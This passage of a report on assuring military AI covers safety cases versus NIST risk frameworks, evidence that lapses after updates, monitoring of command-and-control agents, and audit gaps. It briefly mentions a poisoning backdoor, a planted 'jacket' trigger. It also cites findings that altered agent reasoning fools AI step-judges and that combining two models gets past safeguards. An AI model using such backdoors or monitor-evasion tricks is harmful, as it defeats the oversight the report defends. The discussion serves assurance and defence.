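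More specific standards may come from the consortium of companies and other organisations that NIST renamed and expanded in 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, one of its task groups will draft standards for testing AI and provide tools to help determine whether a system is good enough for its intended use. Another will write templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests, whereas NIST's earlier draft templates covered only datasets and models. The draft standards would then go through an industry-led process, so they are unlikely to help the vehicle's team soon.

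### What the auditor ends up with

Suppose the army had started with an assurance case for the vehicle instead. The team would write claim 2, covering day and night, and look for evidence. After the same 2,000 daylight encounters, the night half of the claim would have no evidence. Goal Structuring Notation marks claims not yet supported with a small diamond. The team could dishonestly remove the diamond by asserting that the daylight results carry over to night, but it would have to write that assertion where a reviewer can read it.

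The table assumes that a competent team has applied each method in full. Few organisations will do that with either.

| The auditor wants to know | After the NIST framework | After an assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| What does the army claim about this vehicle? | Its purpose, the risk tolerance and a decision to proceed | That it is acceptably safe on these roads, by day and night, with supporting claims |
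| What did the tests find? | Reports, test sets, metrics, and a list of risks nobody measured | The same reports, each attached to the claim it supports |
| Why do the results apply at night? | The test conditions and known limits, from which the auditor has to work it out | A written reason, or a visible gap |
| How much evidence was enough? | The army's tolerance, and the uncertainty of the results | The limit stated in claim 2, and a reason why the test supports it |
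| What might be wrong? | Monitoring plans, incident records and complaints | Assumptions and defeaters, both open and answered |
| What else does the army use AI for? | An inventory, policies and training records | Nothing |
| Did anyone consider a solution without AI? | A comparison with other options | Usually nothing |

The difference grows when the vehicle contains parts from several companies. NIST recommends documenting the risks and controls for bought-in components and monitoring them. Adler and Klaes describe modular assurance cases, in which a supplier's claim holds only under stated assumptions and the buyer has to show that it meets them. The supplier might claim that the network detects people at up to 40 metres if the camera sits at least 1.5 metres above the road. If the army then bought a lower vehicle and mounted the camera at one metre, an auditor could see exactly which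 assumption no longer held. The network's entry in a risk register would probably look the same as before.

### What the frameworks do better

NIST's framework does better in the bottom rows of the table. Even from an excellent safety case for the supply vehicle, the army would not learn that a depot 200 kilometres away had bought a similar vehicle on its own budget and let it drive among the staff. It might learn this from an inventory, if the depot reported its purchase. The framework also recommends comparing an AI system with workable alternatives that do not use AI. The army has normally decided to buy the vehicle before anyone writes a safety case, and the case can show that the vehicle is acceptably safe without anyone asking whether a soldier with a van could do the job instead.

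NIST also recommends giving users and the people a system affects a way to report problems, and using their reports in the evaluation. The driver who noticed that the vehicle brakes late in the rain could then tell someone. An assurance case can use such reports as defeaters, but the standard structure of a case doesn't require the army to set up a channel for collecting them.

The other big advantage of general risk frameworks is that they take less work to apply. Suppose the army uses 200 AI tools, most of which do things like summarise documents or sort invoices. If an assurance case takes one engineer three months, covering every tool would take 50 years of work, mostly spent arguing that errors in routine tasks will not hurt anybody. It makes more sense to record every tool in an inventory, briefly assess the risk of each, and save the detailed argument for the few that could injure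 someone. NIST similarly warns that unrealistic expectations about eliminating risk can waste scarce resources.

Criticising these frameworks for not certifying products is also a little unfair, because certification is not their purpose. NIST tells organisations to follow their sector's existing rules on tolerable risk, and recommends that AI safety draw on fields such as transport and healthcare. For a British supply vehicle, following that advice means producing a safety case. The criticism is fair when a supplier or ministry presents compliance with a framework as proof that a product is safe.

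Neither general risk frameworks nor assurance cases have good evidence that they work. In 2023 NIST left evaluating its framework's effectiveness, including whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy, to future work. Assurance cases are decades older, but their supporters cannot point to a convincing test either, so the lack of evidence is not much of a reason to prefer one approach to the other.

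### Hybrids

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) is an attempt to combine the two, proposed for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states. It has four linked parts, which an AI project team works through from planning to use.

The team begins with a questionnaire about the project and its setting. An interactive form uses the answers to generate a report on which rights the system might affect, how much scrutiny it needs and which goals the assurance case should focus on. The team then identifies the people the system will affect and decides how to involve them. Together they assess how serious each harm could be and plan how to reduce it. Finally, the team builds an assurance case with goals such as safety and fairness at the top, and the team's actions and the evidence of them underneath.

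Involving the people who might get hurt solves one problem with safety cases, which engineers tend to write without them. Soldiers who repair vehicles outdoors on the base on wet nights would help list the harms, and they would probably mention that they crouch while they work. The weak point is the underlying evidence, which can show that a team completed an action without showing that the action worked. If the action was to collect 10,000 images taken at night, somebody still has to test whether the network now detects people in the dark. A team could include that test among its actions, and should do so for a vehicle that can kill.

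Leslie and colleagues wrote their proposal for a Council of Europe treaty on AI. The treaty adopted in 2024 excludes national defence, so an army would use their method only by choice.

Kim and colleagues take a different route, borrowing from business accounting. They distinguish an audit, which in their usage examines an AI system's results after deployment, from assurance, which also examines how people built the system and can start much earlier. Their prototype is for assessors from outside the team that builds and runs the system, because they regard the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as mainly tools for organisations to use internally. It has four components:

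- a matrix showing who should be responsible for what at each stage
- interview questions for each group involved, from leaders to the people the system affects
- a rubric that grades both the process and its results against good practice
- a template for the final report, with recommendations

The researchers applied the prototype to two existing systems, one that tags business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early signs that the method is sound, usable in different organisations, and able to find problems specific to a system. They also found that it needs to be flexible and that the timing of an assessment matters.

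This is modest evidence. The researchers who designed the method also ran both trials, and the experts judged how usable it seemed without applying it themselves. Neither system could physically injure anyone, although a bad housing decision can do serious harm. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better results, and they call for longer and larger studies.

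The prototype would give the army an outsider's interviews with the drivers, the developers and the people on the roads, which the vehicle's file lacks. Despite its name, it produces a graded report with recommendations, not an assurance case. The rubric also has to work for document tagging and housing, so an assessor would need to know enough about vehicles to ask about headlamps and crouching soldiers.

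An army could also combine the existing methods, because a file built under the NIST framework already contains much of what a safety case needs. The description of the vehicle's purpose and roads becomes the context, and the risk tolerance helps to define "acceptably safe". The test results become evidence, and the list of unmeasured risks becomes a set of defeaters. The risk owner has to accept the documented residual risks. The team would still have to write the claims and the argument, which is the hardest part, but this is much less work than starting from nothing.

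NIST prescribes no template for profiles, so a defence ministry could write its own and require an argument for any AI system able to injure someone. Deciding which systems those are would be difficult. A unit that wants its vehicle quickly has a reason to describe it as low-risk, just as a British team can rate a project low-risk by counting on an untested emergency brake. A rule based on plain facts, such as whether the software can move a vehicle or release a weapon, would be harder to get around than a risk rating. It would still miss software that harms people indirectly, such as a program that recommends doses of medicine, so the ministry would need to name such uses in the rule.

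## Does the evidence stay valid after a system changes?

Whether a team builds a safety case or follows a risk framework, its file describes the system as it was when it was tested. After the tests, developers will retrain the supply vehicle's network, a mechanic will fit a different camera, and the army may send the vehicle to another country.

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which forces buy military platforms to last for decades, but software changes within days or weeks, and AI models may change within hours. In its example, a system certified in 2025 has to carry models trained on data from 2040 without going through full certification again.

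### Why evidence ages

The record of a test stays true for ever. If the vehicle detected 2,995 people in a row last spring, it will always have done so. But the record supports a claim about today's vehicle only if the vehicle, its surroundings and the people in them still resemble those in the test. At least five kinds of change can undo that resemblance:

- Retraining. Training can adjust every weight in the network, so a fix for one weakness may open another where nobody is looking.
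- New sensors. A camera with a different lens shows the same network different pictures.
- A new theatre. In a snowy country the roads, the light and people's clothing all differ, even though the software is identical.
- Enemy behaviour. Testers may have had two weeks to look for clothing that hides a person. An enemy who watches the vehicle for a year has far longer.
- Memory. An AI agent that keeps notes from one task and uses them in the next can behave differently in June than it did in January, under the same version number.

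Version numbers and a good parts list show that a system has been retrained or given a new camera, but not that the enemy has adapted. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that a well-supported claim can also lapse when calibration, communication or human behaviour changes. Calibration changes are easy to overlook, but a knock that tilts the vehicle's camera by two degrees shifts its view by 1.4 metres at a distance of 40 metres.

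Claim 2, that the vehicle misses at most 1 person in 1,000 encounters, can become false even if the vehicle doesn't change. Suppose the network misses 1 person in 2,000 by day and 1 in 500 after dark. If a third of encounters happen after dark, the average is exactly 1 in 1,000. If new working hours on the base raise that share to half, the average becomes 1 in 800.

Small changes also add up over a long service life, as the modifications to the Nimrod did.

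### One update to the supply vehicle

Suppose the army banned the vehicle from driving after dark in the rain after the network's six misses in 60 wet-night encounters. The developers have since retrained the network with 10,000 extra pictures taken on wet nights, and they want the army to install version 2 and lift the ban. The camera, brakes, radar and computer stay the same.

| Item in the safety case | After the update | Reason |
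|---|---|---|
| Hazard list and site rules | Survive, after a review | The roads and speeds are the same |
| Braking trials (claim 3) | Survive, after a timing check | The brakes and their controller are the same |
| Trials of the emergency radar alone | Survive | The radar runs its own program |
| Trials of radar and network together | Need re-testing | Version 2 may miss different people, including some whom the radar also misses |
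| Clean run of 2,995 encounters (claim 2) | Result lapses, footage survives | The result describes version 1 |
| Attack tests | Need re-testing | Old tricks may fail and new ones may work |
| Ban on driving after dark in the rain | Survives until new tests justify lifting it | The misses that led to it are still the only wet-night results |
| Data card and model card | Need new editions | The training data and the weights have changed |
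| Risk owner's acceptance | Lapses | The owner accepted the risk of version 1 |

The timing check matters because a larger network may take longer to process each picture. At 30 km/h the vehicle covers 8.3 metres a second, so a delay of 0.2 seconds would use up 1.7 metres of the 4-metre safety margin.

An item of evidence stays valid after the network changes only if the part it describes is separate from the network. If the radar's program shares a computer with the network, a network that needs more computing power could slow the radar down, and the team would have to repeat the radar trials too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that components which pass their checks individually can still fail when combined because their assumptions conflict.

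The footage is the most valuable thing the team has kept, because staging another 2,995 encounters would take six weeks, while a computer could run version 2 on the recordings overnight. But version 1 was controlling the brakes during filming. If it reported someone at 30 metres and the vehicle stopped, the recording never shows that person at 20 metres. If version 2 has not reported the person by the point where the vehicle began to brake, the team can't tell whether it would have done so a moment later and has to stage that encounter again.

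The developers must not have trained on the footage or used it to choose between versions. Suppose they retrain the network ten times, and each version has a miss rate exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000. If each version gets a fresh test of 2,995 encounters, it has only a 5% chance of finishing without a miss, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 40%. Replaying the same footage ten times carries a similar risk, because the developers may end up with the version that happens to suit those recordings. The test report should therefore state how many versions they tried.

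A decision on the ban requires new evidence from wet nights. If version 1 misses one crouching person in ten, it would complete 60 encounters without a miss only about once in 500 attempts. If version 2 does so in 60 new encounters, it is almost certainly better. But that result would support only the claim that its miss rate is below about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 encounters without a miss, or three full nights, and the team has to wait for rain.

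Evidence is harder to track across a fleet. If the army updates the network in half of its vehicles, and some vehicles in each half have a different camera, it has four combinations of network and camera, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others. Sofia and colleagues would allow an update on a vehicle only if the evidence still holds for the resulting combination.

### Regression tests and monitors

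Replaying the old footage is a form of regression testing, in which engineers rerun earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. Regression testing is the most mature way to keep evidence current and is routine in both military and civilian software. However, the old tests cover only the problems people thought of at the time.

Search software can look for new failures by varying the conditions in a simulator and steering towards those in which the system comes closest to failing. Sofia and colleagues describe one such tool, OpenSBT, which engineers have used with the Japanese parts maker DENSO on automatic emergency braking for cars. They rate its technology readiness at level 5 to 6 out of 9. They think the same search could look for failures under jamming or false sensor signals, but nobody has yet validated it for defence.

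Tests before release can't catch later changes in the world, so the army also needs monitors in service. The simplest, such as the vehicle's light sensor, compare current conditions with the operational design domain. Others watch for slower shifts, such as a growing share of encounters after dark. Such monitoring is common in finance and healthcare. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is more mature for a system's input data than for the behaviour of AI agents.

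Counting the vehicle's misses is the most direct check, but it is slow. One vehicle meets about 1,200 people in 60 days, so at the miss-rate limit it would miss 1.2 of them on average. If the army set an alarm to sound at four misses in 60 days, the risk of a false alarm would be about 3%. But if the miss rate tripled, the alarm would have only about an even chance of sounding in the first 60 days. Ten vehicles would gather the same evidence in six days, provided that roadside cameras or another independent record showed the misses. A team with one vehicle would do better to track the distance at which the network first reports each person, because that gives 20 readings a day.

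Acting quickly on a change matters as much as detecting it. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a paper from the research arm of the American defence company RTX, proposes that organisations track the assumptions behind their evidence and withdraw the evidence when an assumption fails. One of the two measures it suggests is "invalidation latency", which for the vehicle would be the time between an assumption becoming false and the safety case showing it. If a mechanic fits dimmer headlamps and the safety team hears about it at a monthly review four weeks later, the vehicle may have driven all that time with a safety case that relied on outdated evidence.

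### Safety cases that keep up with the system

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which feed live data into the argument. The team maintaining the case identifies the assumptions most likely to weaken, monitors them, analyses how changes affect confidence in the claims, and responds by changing the system or the case. For the vehicle, the team would link claim 2 to the recorded share of encounters after dark, and a rise from a third to a half would flag the claim for review.

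British aviation rules already expect operators to look for counter-evidence in service, but people do most of that work by hand. Automating it is still largely a research topic, and no armed force appears to have published a safety case of this kind for a fielded AI system.

The Evidential Tool Bus addresses a narrower problem. John Rushby, who later co-wrote *Assurance 2.0*, proposed the idea in 2005, and colleagues at SRI published a working version in 2013. Engineers often check software with several programs, such as one that proves properties of the code and another that looks for common errors. The bus connects these programs through written rules that specify which results together establish a claim, and it records which tool produced each result from which files. When a file changes, engineers can find the claims that depended on it and rerun only the tools that used it.

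This suits the vehicle's brake controller and the radar's short program, where a tool can repeat the whole check in minutes. It helps much less with the network, because no program can run a trial on the base on a wet night. The bus could hold the signed report of such a trial as an input, but people would still have to repeat the trial. The bus is working research software. SRI has also taken part in ARCOS, a Pentagon research programme on automating the review of software evidence, but no published military safety case appears to rely on the bus.

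The Composable Assurance Framework, which Xiaofei Zhao presents in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), extends the idea to machine learning by building it into the development pipeline, the automated steps through which developers train, test and release a model. Each step produces a machine-readable assertion with six parts: the property, a description in words, the way of measuring it, the measured value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a hash of the exact file tested. An assertion about the vehicle might record no misses in 2,995 encounters, with the hash of version 1, a link to the logs, and the camera, roads and weather as context. Version 2 has a different hash, so the assertion cannot be mistaken for a result about version 2.

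Three kinds of rule connect the assertions:

- Propagation carries a property through a change. Zhao merges 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate with 2,000 rated 80% accurate, and the pipeline assigns the result 92%.
- Aggregation combines components. If two models that vote together score 0.8 and 0.6 for robustness, a cautious rule gives the pair 0.6.
- Dependency makes one assertion conditional on another. A model's performance score counts only if the logs show that its training finished properly.

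After a change, the pipeline rechecks only the assertions that depend on what changed and keeps the rest. It can also block a release that breaks a written policy. This would save the vehicle's team a lot of clerical work and make it hard to accidentally present version 1's results as version 2's.

The 92% was calculated without measuring the merged documents. Taking the lower score for the pair of models can also badly overstate their combined safety. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who used two models together got unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model alone complied with less than 3% of such requests. A pipeline that derives a value by rule should label it as a calculation, and a safety case should treat it as an assumption until somebody tests the combination.

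In Zhao's monitoring example, a chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%, probably because users have begun to ask about topics that its documents barely cover. The system alerts the engineers and automatically reinstalls the previous version. But that version would face the same new questions, so there is little reason to expect it to do better. Likewise, a vehicle that suddenly met people in winter camouflage would not become safer by going back to version 1. It should slow down or stop until someone has tested it.

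Zhao describes the study of the framework as a proof of concept, presents one prototype and one chatbot, and reports no use in defence. Zhao proposes adding statements signed by experts for judgements that a number can't capture.

Sofia and colleagues want something similar for whole military platforms, which they call incremental certification. A change to one module would trigger a new review of only the arguments it affects. They recommend demonstrating this between 2027 and 2029 and testing the whole process under realistic conditions by 2030, and fortiss offers to be a partner in the work.

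### Agents that change while they work

All of these methods are easier to apply when the system changes only through discrete updates. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for command and control (how commanders direct their forces). According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department's digital and AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The software builds on work by Palantir, which makes the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and by a newer firm, Lumbra.

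The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The announcement does not specify any tests, pass marks or results. Such a promise may be hard to keep across the whole department. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that an intelligence security official not directly involved in the programme described tracking how every agent performs as a major challenge.

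AI agents at the US Army's cyber command can change quickly. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, describes agents that check in with human teams every day. The teams correct and retrain the agents, and the command gradually lets them do more alone as they prove capable. For now, a human remains involved in all of the work. This is a sensible way to introduce a new tool, but after each retraining, an agent's good record may not apply to the current version. That record also comes from a period when people were catching the agent's mistakes, so it is weaker evidence of how the agent would perform unchecked.

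Richard and colleagues, working in a research programme at the British organisation Arcadia Impact, asked how much confidence existing tests can justify in agents like these. They extracted 240 documented test practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They examined each practice for its assumptions about the system under test, identified eight assumptions in four clusters, and concluded that agents weaken all eight. For three of the clusters, they derived ten assurance claims for testers to aim at.

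| Cluster | What testers usually assume | How agents weaken it | Claims to aim at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability (three assumptions) | They can define the system's behaviour, inputs and connections beforehand | Agents devise their own actions, choose their own sources and may gain tools after approval | The mission has limits; testers can recognise bad steps as well as bad answers; software checks serious actions against rules first |
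| Stability (three assumptions) | Repeated trials are comparable, evidence holds until someone declares a change, and the objective is fixed | Variation accumulates from step to step, memory builds up and priorities shift | Testers can tell a real change from noise; they can trace its cause; corrections spread in time |
| Composability (one assumption) | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send one another free text that no specification fixes | Testers have evidence about the whole assembly; they can observe its internal messages; they can trace failures; they can detect new group behaviour |
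| Supervisability (one assumption) | A person can understand the system and step in | Agents are opaque, fast and numerous | None |

One scenario shows how an agent's memory can invalidate test evidence. The agent maintains a naval task group's shared picture of the ships around it. When the watch changes, the incoming officer inherits this picture, which mixes what the sensors observed with what the agent inferred. The agent's stored inferences influence what it does next, and none of them existed during the tests. But its version number is the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the old results valid, but the navy wants the agent for its ability to remember.

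In such a case the claim may be clear and the test results genuine. Richard and colleagues find the weakness in the argument that connects them, because it assumes that the agent in service behaves like the agent in the test. A programme could therefore complete every required test and still have little reason to believe the results apply at sea. The supply vehicle has the same problem, but a new file or a new camera usually shows when it begins.

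### Claims an agent could still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support broad claims such as "the agent is reliable in command and control". They think four narrower kinds of claim are still possible if the methods mature.

One approach limits the agent to a particular mission. For example, an army might claim only that an agent gives acceptable advice on moving maintenance units within one brigade. This limit is an operational design domain, which is harder to define in war because the enemy helps determine the conditions in which the agent operates.

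Other claims cover the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. A test of the answer alone would pass an agent that recommended the right unit after consulting an out-of-date database. Because people can't read thousands of logs, some researchers have other AI models judge the steps. Richard and colleagues report that changing an agent's written reasoning, but none of its actions, can raise such a judge's false positives by up to 90%. They suggest using these judges to pick out cases for people to examine, not to certify a system.

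Rules that software enforces are easier to check. In one scenario, an agent proposes two reassignments that look alike in a test plan, but one moves a maintenance unit and the other takes away the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force attacks. A separate program could block any order of the second type that a commander hasn't approved, and engineers could test that program thoroughly. But people first have to think of the rule and write it precisely, and "follow the commander's intent" is not precise enough.

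Testers can measure how much an agent's behavior varies by running the same task many times with the same version, tools and starting memory. Small differences between runs build up over a long task. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of going as it did before, a second run matches the first at every step only 82% of the time. Once testers know the normal spread, they can look for changes in behavior that exceed it.

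For agents in service, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as approved and giving it a sample of the same live tasks. If the two disagree, the difference comes from what the working agent has accumulated, which could be useful knowledge or a mistake, so somebody has to check. The copy must stay frozen because gradual decline is otherwise easy to miss. A monitor that compares each week only with the last, and sounds an alarm at a 10% drop, would miss a decline of 2% a week, even though performance would be 41% lower after six months.

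Correcting a mistake is harder than finding it. If an officer tells the naval agent that a supposed warship is a trawler, the old label may remain in summaries the agent has already sent to other agents. Richard and colleagues want evidence that a correction reaches every copy of the mistake that affects a decision, in time to change that decision. They found that current systems often spread corrections poorly.

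### Expiry conditions and owners

Some of the evidence can come only from use, so someone has to keep deciding whether to approve the system. Where nobody can produce the evidence, Richard and colleagues propose managing the remaining uncertainty through "defined expiry conditions and assigned ownership". For the naval agent, a condition might read: "These results expire after 90 days, or sooner if the agent gains a new tool or disagrees with its frozen copy on more than 1 task in 20." The entry would name an officer who must then renew the evidence or else restrict or withdraw the agent.

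An expiry date alone is a crude way to decide when evidence stops being valid. The supply vehicle's brake trials do not lose all their value after 90 days, while its attack tests could be out of date within a week if the enemy finds a new method of attack. Expiry conditions based on events fit the risk better, but they work only if somebody notices the event. Using both makes sense because the date limits how long people can rely on old evidence after an unnoticed change.

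It also matters what happens when the evidence expires. If the agent keeps running, the expiry may go unnoticed, as the open hazards did on the Nimrod. Switching the agent off automatically in the middle of an operation could endanger the people who depend on it. A reasonable middle course for the supply vehicle is to slow it to 18 km/h or have a soldier drive it until the owner renews the evidence. A commander whose staff no longer know how to maintain the picture by hand may have no such fallback, so the army should choose one before it installs the agent.

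Some changes can go ahead without a new approval. Richard and colleagues point to American medical-device rules, which let a manufacturer agree a limited range of changes with the regulator in advance. The army could similarly agree that the vehicle's developers may add training pictures if the type of network stays the same and the new version passes specified tests on hidden footage. The agreement would not cover a change of camera.

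The hardest part is choosing the thresholds for retesting. Nobody yet knows how much an agent's behaviour can change before a force has to test it again, and Richard and colleagues list this as a primary open question. Their study infers the effects of agents on testing from documents, without running any tests, and many of its remedies come from preprints and are untried in command and control. It covers only public material, so classified programmes may have better methods. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts.

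The most serious gap is human supervision, the one cluster for which the study proposes no claims. Supervision depends on research into human behaviour that lies outside the 240 practices, and nobody can judge whether officers rely too much on an agent until its performance has been measured. The Pentagon's assurance that commanders "remain in charge of every decision" with Agent Network concerns human supervision, so none of the study's proposed claims cover it. An officer who approves 99% of an agent's recommendations may be checking an excellent system carefully, or may have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues therefore want forces to record when officers reject a recommendation, and why.

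## Who can check the evidence, and who answers for it?

A log of the recommendations that officers reject is useful only if someone free to object reads it. For most military AI, that reader sees less than the team that produced the evidence. The supplier and the army's programme team see the supply vehicle's test results first, followed by an assessor and a risk owner. Auditors and parliament may later receive a shortened version. The table shows a typical pattern, though contracts and security clearances vary.

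| Reader | Usually sees | Often lacks | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme team | The network, a model card, the supplier's test report | Training images, failed tests | Trade secrets, or data the supplier never had |
| Independent assessor | The team's evidence, with the right clearance | The supplier's internal records | The contract gives access only to the team |
| Risk owner | A summary and a recommendation | Raw results, dissenting opinions | Too little time and specialist knowledge |
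| Government auditor | Documents on request, officials' answers | Some secret programmes | Classification and slow replies |
| Parliament or Congress | Published reports, hearings, some secret briefings | Test results for a particular vehicle | Classification |
| People who walk on the base | Site rules and warning signs | The evidence behind them | Classification, and nobody thinks to ask them |

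### What a supplier can't or won't show

Suppose the supplier started with a commercial image model and trained it further on 50,000 pictures of its own. The supplier can give the army those pictures if the contract requires it, but not the images used to train the original model, because another company holds them and treats them as a trade secret. That company may also have used copyrighted pictures that it would rather not list.

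In a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the American government for Congress, the US Air Force said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the survey report, describes this response.

The army can count misses without knowing how the network was trained. It does need to know whether its test pictures were among the training pictures, but it can mostly avoid this problem by filming new encounters and keeping the footage from the supplier. Sabotage is harder to rule out. If somebody planted training pictures that teach the network to ignore anyone wearing a certain jacket, a test would probably never include the jacket, so the army would have to inspect the training data or how the supplier controlled access to it.

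American officials have known for years that much of this depends on the contract. In 2023, Airforce Technology's *US DoD must have guidance for AI acquisition process* reported that companies interviewed by GAO considered intellectual property and data rights a key issue in AI purchases. By April 2026, GAO had found that the Pentagon and other agencies did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* explains that this limits their ability to reuse contract terms that worked and to improve their tests. A team that negotiates a good clause on evidence therefore has no reliable way to share it with other teams.

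The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy addresses a different supplier restriction, usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the 14 October 2026 report that contains the survey, the strategy says responsible AI should use models free from such policies. That would let the department use a model in more ways, but would not give it a right to see how the company made the model.

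### Independent assessors and the American test office

An assessor can be independent of the developers and still depend on somebody who wants a favourable answer. Asking who pays the assessor, who chooses the tests, who can edit the report and who receives it helps reveal such dependence. An independent assessor can also fail to check the evidence, as the Nimrod's independent adviser did when it signed off reports it had not read.

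The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation is independent in most of these ways. The director is not part of the programmes under test and has a legal right of access to the department's records. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. In his memorandum, he described much of the lost work as redundant and said he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

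The argument about duplication has some merit, because the army, navy and air force have their own test organisations, which run most of the trials. The director's staff approve test plans and judge the results. Cutting that staff leaves the trials in place but removes many of the people who assess them independently of the service that wants the weapon. The office had more than 200 programmes on its oversight list, so 46 people would average more than four each, and an AI system needs specialists in machine learning as well as in ships or missiles.

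The law still requires the operational test and the director's report, but sets no standard for how thoroughly a smaller staff must examine each test. Public reports can also omit details. The office issued two editions of its report for 2021 and included some details only in the restricted one.

MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a December 2025 review in which GAO called for earlier involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing, digital tools and continuous feedback from users. The department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which was that the Navy require test plans to formalise users' input. The Navy thought its existing policy already covered this.

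Involving testers early can make them somewhat less independent. A tester who joins the supply vehicle's developers in the first month may get them to film crouching soldiers before they train any models. A year later, that tester would be judging a design that includes their own advice. The army could use different testers during development and for the final trial, if it had enough of them.

Britain may not have enough qualified people to check the evidence, since its Ministry of Defence has reported a shortage. The ministry says most of its organisations have sought outside challenge during development. Its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021, has members from the ministry, universities, industry and civil society, including critics. The panel had met ten times by October 2025 and has reviewed draft policies and real cases. Its role is advisory, and a team can't cite its meetings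 as evidence that, for example, a vehicle detects people.

The ministry prefers a more modest arrangement, in which units appoint working-level AI officers in a role modelled on existing safety and mishap programmes. These officers pass on guidance and report incidents. They would have little independence, but they would be close to the evidence. One of them might be the first on the base to hear that the vehicle brakes late in the rain.

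### What the risk owner receives

The risk owner usually has to decide from a summary. If the team reports "2,995 encounters, no misses", the owner may never learn that the observers counted radar stops as detections. One remedy is to send the risk owner the assessor's unedited report, along with any refusal to sign.

In Britain, teams manage most AI risks locally, and senior owners escalate the more significant ones. A local owner knows the roads and the soldiers, but may also be short of drivers and want the vehicle running soon.

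Commanders and soldiers later make decisions that depend on the same evidence. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026) that warfighters will be responsible for deciding when to deploy AI systems, so they need to understand the systems' limits. A corporal who dispatches the supply vehicle could use a single page instead of the full safety case, provided it states the ban on driving after dark in the rain and the reason for it.

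### What the American auditor found

GAO's October report is one of the few public accounts of how military AI projects apply Pentagon guidance. Congress asked for it through a Senate committee report. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

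EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four of the ten respondents said no requirements for their project matched the department's responsible-AI tenets. Seven said that their system's outputs would be continuously monitored after fielding, and three did not know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Answers about organisation were more favourable. All ten had taken at least one step on governance, nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done something similar for oversight activities.

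An auditor can learn a lot from a "don't know" answer, because monitoring a vehicle requires choosing sensors, storing records and assigning someone to read them, mostly before fielding. The answers may still be less alarming than they look. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that some projects were at an early stage, when a monitoring plan may reasonably not exist. The four projects that had found no operational risks deserve more concern than they may get, because an early project that lists no risks may not have looked for any.

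GAO warns that the ten projects surveyed can't represent the department, which had reported 378 by February 2026 and probably had more. Even if the ten had been drawn at random, finding four that fell short would be consistent with anywhere from about 12% to 74% of all projects falling short. The respondents were also describing their own projects. They answered between June and August 2025, so their answers were more than a year old by publication, although GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026.

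In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts, including an AI ethicist, for its Responsible AI Division, which should help these teams. It had filled three by February 2026. That is one person for every 126 reported projects, although the division gives guidance and doesn't have to check each project. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the other posts during a restructuring.

The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

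According to GAO, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is in charge of both developing and deploying AI across the department and overseeing whether it is responsible. Officials said the division's job was to speed up adoption through rigorous assessment while streamlining policy barriers. Those aims can conflict when an assessment turns out badly. In August 2025 the department moved the whole office under the official in charge of research and engineering, so it no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary.

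The tenets are a weak basis for an audit because, as Czyz pointed out, they come from a memorandum and not a department instruction. GAO could therefore report that four projects had no matching requirements, but could not say that they had broken a binding rule. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed.

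Classification limits which tools teams can use as well as who can read the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO that responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Teams with the most sensitive systems, which outsiders can see least, may therefore have to work without the department's own checklists.

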